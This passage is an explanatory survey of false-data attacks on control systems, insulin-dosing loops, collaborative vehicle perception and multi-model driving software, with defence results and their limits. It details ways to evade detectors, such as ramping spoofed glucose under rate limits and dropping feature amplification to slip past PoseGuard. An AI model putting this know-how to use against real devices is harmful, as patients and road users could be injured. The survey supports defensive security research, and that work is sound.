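Khojasteh and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, whatever learning method the attacker uses. The limit depends on how much information the commands and readings give about a, and it is loose for short listening times. In the same example, where a can lie anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9, the limit is 69% for an attacker who has observed nothing, while guessing a = 0 would succeed about 37% of the time.

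The defender can make the attack harder by adding random noise to the commands, even if the attacker can read them. In simulations, this lowered the attacker's success rate but greatly reduced control quality. The original controller cancelled the plant's own motion completely, so the state varied only with natural disturbances and had a standard deviation of 1. Noise with a variance of 9 raises that standard deviation to about 3.2, and a variance of 16 raises it to about 4.1.

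Khojasteh and colleagues say this benefit arises because the noise worsens the attacker's estimate, though they warn that strong noise can speed up some learning methods. Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead explain that stronger commands make the false readings larger, so any error in the attacker's model becomes easier to detect. The second explanation fits better with the fact that varied commands usually make a plant easier to learn.

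Rangi and colleagues also derived how long such an attack can stay hidden. The expected time to detection is roughly

log(1/ε)/C

where a smaller ε demands more certainty from the defender. C is the average of (model error × false reading)²/(2σ²), and σ² is the variance of the plant's noise. Suppose the model error is 0.1, the false readings have a typical size of 1, and σ = 1. Then C is 0.005, and with ε = 0.01, or about 95% confidence, detection takes about 920 steps. If the false readings are twice as large, it takes about 230. The formula becomes exact only for very small ε, so these figures are rough.

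For a broad class of controllers, they also proved a lower bound on the energy the defender must put into the commands. Halving the detection time doubles this bound. If the attacker halves the model error, the defender needs at least four times as much energy to detect the attack in the same time. Because the defender does not know when an attack will begin, it must keep the commands this strong all the time. To stay hidden twice as long, the attacker must listen for about twice as long beforehand.

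## Insulin dosing from glucose readings sent by radio

Adding random noise to a power grid's commands can expose an attacker, but it is hard to justify when the commands are doses of insulin. People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin. Too little lets their blood glucose rise, and too much can push it low enough to cause a seizure, coma or death. Many of them now use an automated system for part of the dosing, and it receives their glucose readings by radio.

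### From the sensor to the pump

The loop runs through these parts:

glucose sensor → radio link → forecast → dosing rule → pump → patient

A sensor on the body measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to a phone or directly to the pump, often over Bluetooth. Software forecasts the patient's glucose, a dosing rule turns the forecast into a dose, and the pump delivers it. *SAMD* (2026), which presents a tool for finding false-data attacks on AI-enabled medical devices, describes a version in which the phone passes the readings to a learned model in the cloud. An attacker could falsify the readings in the sensor, on the phone or on the links between the devices.

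Most systems on sale do not use a neural network for this. According to Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, most combine a predictive model of the patient's glucose with fixed safety rules. They adapt a few settings to the patient over time. ADCES (2026), the US association of diabetes educators, compares five systems:

| System | What adapts to the patient | What the user sets |
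|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Background insulin, recalculated daily | Target, active insulin time |
| Omnipod 5 | Background insulin, recalculated at each pod change | Target |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | Not listed | Background rates, correction factor |
| twiist | Not listed | Background rates, maximum rate, target range |
| iLet | Background, meal and correction doses | Target |

The iLet learns the most, starting from the patient's weight and working out doses from daily glucose patterns. False readings over several days could therefore cause wrong doses at the time and also poison its later dosing.

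Some products that recommend doses use neural networks. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) lists one such product, d-Nav, among the AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved.

### What one false reading does

Suppose a patient's target is 110 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood) and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. A simple correction rule is then

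dose = (reading − 110)/50

| True glucose | Reported glucose | Dose | Glucose after the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 0.2 units | 110 |
| 120 | 180 | 1.4 units | 50 |

A glucose level below 70 counts as low, and the risk of serious complications rises below 54. The false reading has caused the patient's glucose to go from a near-perfect level to a dangerous one.

Control-IQ, the software in the t:slim X2 and Mobi pumps, uses a more cautious rule. It gives an automatic correction only when it forecasts glucose above 180, and then delivers 60% of the calculated dose, according to NHS Forth Valley's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026). If false readings produced a forecast of 181, this patient would get 0.85 units and fall from 120 to about 77. If they produced a forecast of 250, the patient would get 1.68 units and fall to 36.

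Control-IQ also limits each correction to 6 units and allows at most one an hour, according to the German Diabetes Society's *Tandem t slimX2 with Control IQ* (2022). For this patient, the 6-unit limit would apply only if the forecast exceeded 610, so it would offer no protection here.

### Limits based on the body

Glucose cannot jump from 120 to 180 mg/dL in the five minutes between two readings. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) uses limits of 3 mg/dL for a rise over five minutes and 5 mg/dL for a fall. The false reading implies a rise of 60 mg/dL. Software that rejected it and kept the last accepted value of 120 would give the correct dose of 0.2 units.

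An attacker who knows the limit can raise the false reading by 3 mg/dL each time and reach 180 after 20 readings, or 100 minutes. In daily life, the limit has to allow for glucose rising much faster after a meal, so the attacker would need less time. At 3 mg/dL per minute, the false reading would reach 180 in 20 minutes.

A second limit caps how much correction insulin can be active at once. Insulin works for hours, so dosing software tracks how much from earlier doses is still active. If it did not account for this while the false reading of 180 continued, it would add another 1.4 units at every correction. With a cap of 1 unit, the patient gets 1 unit and falls to 70, the edge of the safe range, instead of 50.

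If the attack continues, the cap only delays the harm. Once the first unit has worn off, the reading still shows 180, the software gives another unit, and the simple rule predicts a glucose level of 20. But the delay gives the patient a few hours to feel the symptoms or check with a finger-prick. The cap also slows treatment of real highs, since a true 250 needs 2.8 units.

Neither limit helps much against an attacker who hides low blood sugar. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), a study of bedside monitors, calls this a covert attack, in which false readings stay below the alarm thresholds while the patient needs help. If a glucose system receives 100 when the true value is 60, it sounds no alarm and may keep delivering insulin.

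Blocking the readings is easier to notice. ADCES reports that the t:slim X2 and Mobi return to their programmed background rates after 20 minutes without data. The iLet asks the user to enter finger-prick readings, and it stops delivering insulin after 72 hours without its sensor.

### False readings in a learned forecast

Elnawawy and colleagues tested how a published neural network that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead responds to false sensor readings. They used eight weeks of recordings from six people with type 1 diabetes. Their attacker could read other data on the phone, such as meals and insulin doses, but could change only the sensor readings, on the Bluetooth link. The false readings had to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. An attack succeeded if the network predicted high glucose when the true level was normal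 or low.

| True level | Patient | Success, fasting | Success, after a meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hardest to attack | 67.4% | 44.2% |
| Normal | Easiest to attack | 100% | 97.9% |
| Low | Hardest to attack | 72.4% | 28.0% |
| Low | Easiest to attack | 100% | 100% |

The study did not simulate the doses or the patients' response, so these figures do not measure rates of harm. A fasting forecast of 126 counts as a successful attack, but under the simple correction rule it leads to a dose of only 0.32 units, which would lower a true glucose level of 100 to 84. The after-meal results are more worrying because a forecast above 180 leads to a dose of at least 1.4 units. High forecasts are also unsurprising when the readings are high. A forecast that repeated the last reading would have failed every time, so the network was less vulnerable than that method for some patients.

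The same group then studied detectors that screen readings before they reach the forecast, using data from 12 patients (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025, *Learning from the Good Ones*). A detector trained on all 12 missed more false readings in patients whose glucose was often high, because a false 180 looked normal for them. Compared with training on everyone, training on only the three patients who were hardest to attack raised the share of false readings caught by 27.5% for a nearest-neighbour detector and 16.8% for another common type. The nearest-neighbour detector's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, fell by 5%.

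*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) added false readings to the training data and also tested the method on two hospital datasets. Averaged over the three datasets, the method caught 16.2% more false inputs than ordinary training when the attacker did not know the forecasting model, and 3.93% more when the attacker did. In both cases the attacker did not know about the detector, so did not try to evade it.

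False alarms could be a serious obstacle in daily use. *ROAST* sets several detectors' thresholds at the median score of their training data. A detector trained only on normal readings would flag about half of all normal readings, or about 144 a day at one reading every five minutes. A median threshold makes more sense for the method's own training data, half of which are false readings, but a patient's ordinary day contains no attack.

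### Monitors that combine medical rules with learned models

A monitor can also check the dose. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, wrote medical rules for when a dose is unsafe and used simulated data to fit the thresholds to each patient. Their monitor prevented 54% of the hazards in simulation.

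*KnowSafe*, the successor, adds learned models in three steps:

1. One neural network forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead. During training, it incurs a penalty for forecasts that change faster than the body allows.
2. If the forecast leaves the range from 70 to 180, a planning program finds a gradual path back to the target.
3. A second network chooses doses that follow the path, after training with a penalty for breaking medical rules. One rule is to stop insulin when glucose is below a set limit.

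Zhou and colleagues tested it with 20 simulated patients and two dosing programs. They ran 882 simulations per patient, each covering 12.5 hours, and falsified either the glucose value inside the dosing software or the dose itself. Some attacks added or subtracted 32 or 64 mg/dL, while others froze a value or set it to an extreme. Of the 17,640 runs, 6,545 (37%) became hazardous without a monitor, meaning that glucose left the safe range. The researchers repeated those runs with different monitors:

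| Monitor | Hazards prevented | Runs with glucose below 54 |
|---|---|---|
| *KnowSafe* | 92.8% | 0 |
| Learned copy of the dosing program | 85.4% | 39 |
| Learned models without medical rules | 52.7% | 66 |
| Medical rules alone | 50.9% | 370 |
| Model of the body, one step ahead | 21.1% | 716 |

The rules alone gave the right kind of action but not the right amount of insulin. The learned models gave exact amounts, but these sometimes broke the rules. The model of the body predicted only five minutes ahead, which is too short a time for a drug that works over hours.

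False alarms make the learned copy of the dosing program a worse second choice than it otherwise appears. It intervened in 96.9% of the runs that were already safe and created a new hazard in 21.3% of them. *KnowSafe* intervened in 5.4% of these runs and created no new hazards.

The simulated patients did not eat or exercise, which made the test easier than real life. *KnowSafe*'s short-range forecasts had a typical error of 0.38 mg/dL in one simulator and 2.85 mg/dL in the other. On two sets of recordings from real patients, the errors were 6.35 and 7.69 mg/dL.

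*From Prediction to Practice* (2026) warns that a model trained on real recordings from automated systems may learn that insulin raises glucose, because these systems give more insulin when glucose is rising. A monitor that relies on such a model could allow an overdose. Medical rules that do not depend on the recordings are a useful check on this error.

*KnowSafe* also assumes its own glucose readings are true. In the earlier example, if the attacker changes 120 to 180 inside the dosing software, the monitor still receives 120, forecasts the fall to 50 and replaces the dose. But if the attacker changes the reading on the radio link, both programs receive 180 and the dose looks right. Elnawawy and colleagues studied the radio attack.

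Zhou and colleagues also ran a test with falsified sensor readings. They added a cumulative-sum alarm and, when it went off, replaced the suspect readings with estimates based on earlier trusted ones. The share of hazards prevented fell only from 92.8% to 88.7%. This result depends on the alarm detecting the attack, and the researchers left more advanced sensor attacks to future work.

### The recalled pumps and the US rules

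The best-known security flaw in insulin pumps let an attacker change a pump's settings directly, without tampering with glucose readings or a forecast. In 2019, the FDA warned that someone near certain Medtronic MiniMed pumps could connect to them by radio and make them deliver too much insulin or none. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the recall covered 11 models. About 4,000 US patients were using them. Medtronic could not fix the pumps with an update, so the FDA advised patients to replace them.

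MedTech Dive (2019) reported that the FDA gave a related recall of remote controls its most serious rating, Class I. Medtronic extended that recall in October 2021 to anyone who might still be using the remote controls.

A limit on glucose readings would not have stopped such an attack, because the attacker's commands go straight to the pump. Message signing would block commands from outsiders, and a dose limit inside the pump would restrict the damage from any that got through. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest putting their monitor inside the pump, close to where the insulin leaves it.

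US law became stricter in March 2023, when section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect. It covers new applications for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, provide updates, and list the software components. The manufacturer must also have processes to keep the device and related systems reasonably secure. Devices approved under older applications can stay in use without meeting these requirements.

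The reference to related systems matters because a dosing app may work with a sensor, phone and pump from three different companies. Elnawawy and colleagues examined the documents for 20 AI-enabled medical devices and found that manufacturers rarely considered the security of connected equipment.

There is no known case of such an attack harming a patient. A June 2022 version of FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* states that the agency had no reports of harm from the recalled pumps. In January 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a real attack on a blood glucose management system. An attack could be hard to recognise, though, because low glucose is a common side effect of ordinary insulin treatment.

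## Cars that share what their sensors detect

A car that uses *collaborative perception* acts partly on data from other people's cars. Each participating car broadcasts what its sensors detect, and the receiving car combines these broadcasts with its own sensor data. A car waiting to turn left behind a parked lorry could learn about an oncoming vehicle from another car across the junction. Sharing helps most when the receiving car can't detect something itself, but that is also when it is least able to check the data it receives.

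### Three kinds of shared data

Most of this research uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. A neural network converts the points into a *feature map*, a grid of learned numbers that describes each patch of road. It then uses this map to produce a list of objects, each with a box that gives its position, size and heading. Cars can share the points, the feature map or the list of objects.

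| Shared data | Usual name | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | Early fusion | Keeps all the detail | Very large messages |
| Feature maps | Intermediate fusion | Good accuracy with smaller messages | Cars need the same model or a way to translate between models |
| Detected objects | Late fusion | Small messages, works with any model | Loses detail |

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes feature maps as the dominant approach to sharing sensor data, but published standards use object lists. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two of these standards, J3224 from SAE International and the Collective Perception Message from the European standards body ETSI.

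An attacker who controls one participating car is an insider, so the false data go out with the car's own valid signature.

### Invented and erased objects

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested what one such car can do, using 300 simulated traffic scenes for each type of attack, with three to five participating cars. The attacker tried to make a non-existent vehicle appear to a chosen victim or a real one disappear.

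| Shared data | Invented object appeared | Real object disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

When cars share lists of detected objects, inventing a car is trivial because the attacker only has to add a box to its list. Erasing a real car almost never works, because leaving it off the attacker's list has no effect if an honest car still reports it. When cars share raw sensor points or feature maps instead, the attacker can hide a real car by adding data that disguise it or outweigh the honest data about it.

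The researchers also recorded three lidar-equipped cars at Mcity, a test town in Michigan, and replayed the recordings with false data through Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one scene, a phantom car crossing the victim's path appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to let it pass. In another, the attacker hid an approaching car until it was too late to react, and Apollo reported a collision.

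Their defence compares *occupied space*. Along with its usual data, each car sends a simple map that marks every part of the road as occupied, free or unknown. The receiving car then takes three steps:

1. It shifts moving objects in each map to where they should be at the same moment.
2. It merges the maps, treating areas of disagreement as unknown unless its own sensors cover them.
3. It compares the merged map with the detected objects. A box in free space suggests an invented object, and an occupied patch without a box suggests an erased one.

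The first step, aligning the maps, matters because a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in the tenth of a second between lidar frames. When the researchers added delays of this length, alignment raised the share of false objects caught from 35% to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues report that, without these delays, the defence detected 91.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate below 3%. Their breakdown by type of attack gives lower figures, between 81% and 84%. The attacker can falsify its own map to match its lie, but the check still works if an honest car can see the place in question. In the simulated scenes, honest cars' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 m of the victim and 95.6% within 30 m. Coverage would be lower on a road where few cars take part.

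### Shifting a real car by half a metre

Maps never match perfectly, so the check has to ignore small conflicts. An invented car 4 m long and 2 m wide covers 8 m² of free road. If the attacker makes a real car of that size appear 0.5 m to one side, its false position covers only 2 m² of free road. In Zhang, Zhang and Mao's example, the check ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 m².

Their 2026 attack exploits this gap. In a *move-in* attack, a car driving safely in the next lane appears to drift toward the victim, which brakes unnecessarily. In a *move-out* attack, a real obstacle appears to be out of the victim's path, so the victim brakes too late. In the driving tests, they aimed to keep the apparent position within 0.5 m of the true one.

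Such a small error matters because a car reacts to where it expects other vehicles to be. A *tracker* links detections from frame to frame to estimate each vehicle's speed and direction, and a prediction model extends its path into the future. Suppose the false shifts in three successive frames are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 m. At ten frames a second, the neighbouring car seems to be moving sideways at

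0.15 m / 0.1 s = 1.5 m/s

If it continued like this for two seconds, it would move another 3 m and end up almost a full lane from its true position. A real tracker smooths out some of the change. Zhang and colleagues found that shifts of up to 0.5 m produced a tracking error of about 1.4 m, which typically led to an average error of 3 to 5 m in the predicted path.

To create the shift, the attacker computes the feature map its car would have produced with the target in the false position. The attacker then amplifies these values to outweigh the honest cars' data, and a small neural network makes final corrections. The computation took 36 milliseconds on a server, fast enough to keep up with the lidar.

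### How often the shift works

The researchers first tested single frames, with larger shifts of 0.5 to 2.0 m. They used the simulated dataset OPV2V and V2X-Real, which contains recordings from real vehicles and roadside sensors. An attack succeeded if the detected box and the intended false box had an overlap score above 0.5, where the score is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. On OPV2V, the attack succeeded in 75% of cases against the fusion model AttFusion, 93% against CoBEVT and 94% against V2VNet. On V2X-Real, it succeeded in 76% of cases against AttFusion.

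They then limited the shift to 0.5 m, attacked three frames in a row and measured how the victim's predictions changed. They counted a case as dangerous if the victim predicted that the other car would come within 3 m, which would trigger emergency braking in common driving software. This happened in 19% to 50% of the simulated cases but only 7% to 11% of the real ones. One likely reason for the gap is that the cars in the real recordings were further apart. Without an attack, the average predicted closest distance was about 7.1 m in those recordings and 4.6 m in the simulated data.

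Neither test let the victim react, so the researchers also ran the attacks in a closed-loop simulation.

| Attack | Result | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Move-in | Braking on a clear road | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Move-out | Braking too late | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The move-in attacks reduced the victim's speed by 11.7 km/h on average, or 52%, within a second. Some move-out attacks ended in collisions at 12 to 14 km/h. In other runs the attack failed because the tracker absorbed the shift or the planner had left enough room.

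With only 12 runs, a measured rate of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 91%. The simulation also had only two participating cars, the victim and the attacker, so no honest third car could contradict the false data. In the single-frame tests, honest cars close to the target made the attack slightly less accurate but did not stop it.

### Why earlier defences miss small shifts

Zhang and colleagues tested earlier defences with thresholds that gave false alarms in 5% of clean cases, so a detector that guessed at random would catch 5% of attacks. The defence that compares occupied space caught 47% to 73% of the larger shifts on the simulated data. It caught 5% to 13% of shifts of at most 0.5 m, and none of the other earlier defences did better on those.

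In one of these, ROBOSAC, the receiving car picks a few other cars at random, combines their data with its own, and compares the detected objects with what it sees alone. If the two lists differ too much, it tries another subset. This works against an attacker who fills the scene with errors. But if a scene has 20 real objects and the attacker invents one, the lists still share 20 of 21 objects, or 95%. Liu and colleagues required only 30% agreement in their own tests of ROBOSAC. If the attacker shifts a detected car's box, the change may not count as a disagreement, because the false box still overlaps the true one.

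LUCIA, a 2025 defence, uses *trust scores on features*. It measures how much each car's feature map differs from the others and gives less weight to the outliers. The comparison covers the whole map, about 140,000 locations, but the shift changes only about 50 of them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker's average trust score fell from 0.509 to 0.494, too little to affect the result.

### Checking individual objects

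The new defence, PoseGuard, makes the same kind of comparison one object at a time. It picks out objects that could affect the car's driving decisions and compares the shared detection of each one with what the car's own sensors show. If the two differ, it compares the feature maps only within that object's box, so that thousands of unaffected locations don't obscure the attacker's changes.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of the half-metre attacks on simulated data and 49% to 53% on the real recordings. It also flagged all 22 closed-loop runs. The single-frame tests show that these results depend heavily on the attacker amplifying the false features.

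| Fusion model and data | Without amplification: succeeded | Without amplification: detected | Full attack: succeeded | Full attack: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 41.7% | 9.3% | 75.0% | 96.0% |
| V2VNet, simulated | 67.7% | 15.0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.3% | 98.0% |
| AttFusion, real | 58.0% | 9.0% | 76.0% | 80.5% |

An attacker who knows about PoseGuard could therefore leave out the amplification, succeed about half the time and usually go undetected. The defence is still useful because it makes the attack less reliable, but its high detection rates apply only to an attacker who does not adapt.

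### What a 5% false-alarm rate means

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean cases exceed it. If this rate applies to every frame, a car that checks one object at ten frames a second gets

10 × 0.05 = 0.5 false alarms per second

or one every two seconds and 1,800 an hour. The occupied-space check, at 3%, would give 1,080. Since real attacks would be rare, almost every alarm would be false.

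Whether this is tolerable depends on how the car responds. Ignoring other cars' data about one object for a tenth of a second would usually do little harm, but braking or reporting a nearby car as malicious 1,800 times an hour would make the system unusable.

PoseGuard's first two steps should reduce the number of false alarms, because most objects never reach the final comparison. If only one frame in 50 contained an object that reached it, there would be 36 false alarms an hour. The researchers applied only the final comparison when they measured the detection rates, so the true figure is unknown.

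The car could also wait for three alarms in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, this would cut false alarms to about four an hour. But the half-metre attack lasted only three frames, and under the same assumption, a defence that catches 80% of attacked frames would catch all three only 51% of the time (0.8³). False alarms would also be more frequent if a poor view of an object caused errors in several successive frames.

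### A separate record for each object

Another way to reduce false alarms is to collect evidence over time, but the usual method has a weakness. Suppose a car reports 20 objects in every frame and lies about one of them. A simple trust score is

trust = (1 + correct reports)/(2 + all reports)

After ten frames, the car has made 190 correct reports and 10 false ones, so its score is 191/202, or 0.95. More frames would not lower the score, because the correct reports accumulate as well. If the receiver keeps a separate score for each object, the false object's score is 1/12, or 0.08.

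SABER, the defence that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, uses this idea. It uses a cumulative sum to pick out cars whose reports repeatedly contradict the others' about the same nearby object. It then scores each of these cars on that object alone, using only other cars' reports as evidence, and a car's lowest score limits how far the receiver trusts it. Detection depends on excluding the suspect's own reports. When the researchers included them without changing the alarm threshold, detection of objects erased from shared lists fell from 90% to 6%, and detection of invented objects fell from 100% to zero.

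SABER was compared with older defences in simulated traffic. Each attack on the feature maps lasted ten frames and targeted one object. MATE, an earlier defence, keeps a running trust score for each car across all objects.

| Defence | Attackers flagged, erased object | Attackers flagged, invented object | Honest cars flagged before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 3.9% | 1.9% | 0% to 2.9% |
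| LUCIA | 30.0% | 27.1% | 25% to 27% |
| MATE | 94.7% | 34.3% | 22% to 28% |
| SABER | 85.9% | 87.6% | 0% to 1.3% |

With MATE or LUCIA, the receiver would distrust about one in four honest neighbours. LUCIA did much better against a different attack, which disturbed the whole feature map while erasing an object. It flagged 91% of those attackers.

SABER would probably not stop the half-metre shift. It treats two boxes as the same object if their overlap score is at least 0.3, and a 2 m wide car shifted 0.5 m sideways still scores 0.6. It may also be unable to gather enough evidence in three frames. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that attacks of one or two frames can end before the defence responds, and that an attacker can switch targets to spread out the contradictions. If only one honest car sees the object, the receiver may be unable to tell which of two conflicting reports is true.

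### Several attackers at once

Defences that trust the majority weaken as the number of attackers grows. Suppose the receiver judges each of five cars by how much its report differs, on average, from the other four reports. Honest cars all report 0 and attackers all report 10.

| Attackers | Attacker's average distance | Honest car's average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5 |
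| 3 | 5 | 7.5 |

With two attackers, the gap has already shrunk from 7.5 to 2.5. With three, the honest cars look like the outliers.

In *GLST*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on OPV2V with one to four attackers. The scores below are average precision, which combines missed and false detections into a number between 0 and 1. Without an attack, the system scored 0.91.

| Attackers | No defence | LUCIA | ROBOSAC | GLST |
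|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker, but it was nearly useless against two, when its average trust scores were 0.68 for honest cars and 0.62 for attackers. GLST combines three comparisons. It measures how far each car's whole feature map differs from the others, looks more closely at areas where the receiver is uncertain, and checks whether the pattern in those areas resembles the receiver's own.

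The attackers in these tests worked at the same time, but each computed its false data independently. A coordinated group might do more damage. GLST also relies on the receiving car's own data being untampered, and an attacker could falsify those too, for example by firing laser pulses at its lidar.

### When the receiver cannot trust its own sensors

*All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for this situation that uses the previous frame as the reference, because traffic changes little in a fraction of a second. In their tests, the similarity between objects detected in successive frames was about 0.8 in normal traffic and rarely more than 0.3 under attack.

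When the similarity drops, the receiver splits the cars, including itself, into two groups. It combines each group's data separately and compares the result with the last trusted frame. A group should pass only if it contains no attackers. If there are k attackers and the groups are random, a group avoids all of them with a probability of about 1/2^k. The receiver can therefore estimate the number of attackers from η, the share of checks that pass:

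k = log₂(1/η)

If a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two attackers. The receiver identifies them as the cars that are never in a group that passes. To speed up the search, it chooses the next groups using its current estimate of which cars are attackers.

With five cars, two of them malicious, one type of attack reduced average precision from 80.7 to 17.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the defence restored it to 68.9. A car using only its own sensors scored 56.4, so sharing with the defence was still better than not sharing. The defence recovered about 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy, depending on the attack. It needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC.

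With five cars, the method reached an answer within about two to five frames. With 15 cars it took about 100 frames (10 seconds at ten frames a second), and with 20 it took up to 500 (50 seconds). It also has to assume that the first frame contains no malicious data.

A reference that changes with every frame can follow a gradual change, which is the same weakness as in the water plant's retraining detector. Yu and colleagues tested attacks that caused obvious damage. But a half-metre shift of one car would leave the object list almost unchanged, so the similarity would probably stay high and the defence would never trigger its search for an attacker.

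### Making an honest car look like the attacker

Trust defences treat a car that disagrees with the others as faulty or lying. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this without sending false messages. The attacker places a specially shaped object on the road, such as a hollow structure that reflects lidar pulses from the side but lets them through from behind. The car behind the object accurately reports that its sensor detects no obstacle, while cars to the side report one. The defence then wrongly flags the car behind, and the others stop using its data.

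In the worst case, a defence flagged or suppressed the honest victim in 88% of scenes, and average precision fell by up to 6 percentage points. Most tests used simulated objects or added them to recorded scenes. The researchers also built full-size prototypes and confirmed that the shapes had the intended effect, using a real lidar on a closed road with everything stationary. The attacker needs no credentials but must know the perception model and the defence in advance.

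Each car can partly remedy this by running the same check on its own data. If part of the scene looks suspicious, the car marks it as uncertain, and the other cars leave that part out when they judge the car. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%, depending on the defence and the test. An attacker could also mark the false data as uncertain, but the receiver would then ignore that data.

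The attack also makes false alarms harder to deal with. A more sensitive defence detects smaller falsifications, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to exploit disagreements that arise without tampering.

### How much the attacker has to know

Most of the feature-map attacks assume that the attacker has full access to the perception model. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic when all cars use the same model, because the attacker's own car contains a copy. Extracting a model from a commercial car would be harder than downloading one of the open-source models used in these studies, and manufacturers may have unpublished defences.

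A fleet whose cars run different models is still vulnerable. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the victim used a different model and software translated between the two kinds of feature map. The attacker also did not need to know the victim's prediction model. If cars share object lists, which the published standards use, an attacker can add a fake car or change a real car's position without using a model.

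More importantly, there is little evidence that collaborative perception is in everyday use, which limits the risk today. Zhang and colleagues cite road trials in Germany, France, the United States and Japan, and none of these studies attacked a system in service. Manufacturers therefore still have time to decide how much a car should rely on other cars' reports. A car could ignore shared data about anything its own sensors detect well. This would block many move-in attacks, because the target is usually in plain view. But Zhang, Zhang and Mao warn that nobody has found a reliable way to do this without losing reports about hidden objects, which are the main reason for sharing.

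## An attack planned across several models in one vehicle

A car that ignores other cars' reports still runs several learned models. An attacker who fools one of them may be able to put the car in a situation where another is easier to fool. In November 2026, Choi and colleagues published a method for planning such attacks. Their long-term aim is to make these systems more robust, and designers could use the same method to find the easiest route of attack through their own software.

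### A car as a set of states

Driving software often divides the task into a few states, with rules for switching between them. The simplified car in this method can be stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing or parking. Different models matter in different states, so the attacker's chances change when the car changes state.

In the main example, the attacker wants the car to stop as soon as possible. The attacker knows all the states and switching rules but little about the models, so each attempt to trigger an action succeeds only with some probability. The attacker also has an estimate of how the car behaves without interference.

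An attacker with limited power, whose attempts can fail, needs a *policy*, which gives the best action to attempt in every state the car might be in. If every attempt succeeded, the attacker would only need the shortest route to the target state. The best policy depends partly on how engineers tuned the car. If the camera detects a false obstacle, a cautious car slows down and may stop. A car tuned to keep moving drives around the obstacle, so the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes.

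### Finding the best action in each state

Choi and colleagues compute the policy with a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of decisions made one after another. It consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and a reward. Its main assumption, as *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) explains, is that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

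Safety engineers have already used this kind of model to look for failures that involve no attacker. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) used one to find the most likely ways a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system could allow a near miss.

In the attack model, the probability that the car moves from state s to state s′ when the attacker attempts action a is

T(s, a, s′) = α(s, a) × [a leads to s′] + (1 − α(s, a)) × Σ P(b|s) × [b leads to s′]

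Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The first term covers a successful attempt, which has probability α(s, a). The second covers a failed attempt, after which the car acts as it would have without the attack. P(b|s) is the probability that the car takes action b without interference, and the sum adds these probabilities for all actions that lead to s′.

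Suppose a car is decelerating, and the attacker has a 0.8 chance of making it stop. If the car would have stopped anyway 30% of the time, the probability of stopping is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86.

The attacker gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target state and 0 for any other state. A discount factor γ shrinks the reward with each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, stopping the car is worth 0.81 after two steps and 0.59 after five.

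### Two routes to a stopped car

Suppose a car is lane keeping, and a failed attempt leaves it in its current state. The attacker can stop it by one of two routes:

- **Via decelerating:** the chances are 0.5 for the first step and 0.8 for the second, so the attacker succeeds in two steps with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.
- **Via parking:** the chances are 0.5 and 0.3, which gives 0.15.

The attacker chooses to attack while the vehicle is decelerating. The engineers then harden the models used in that state, perhaps by training them on false inputs, and cut the attacker's chance of success there from 0.8 to 0.2. The overall probability of success by that route falls to 0.10, but the attacker switches to the parking state, where the overall probability is still 0.15.

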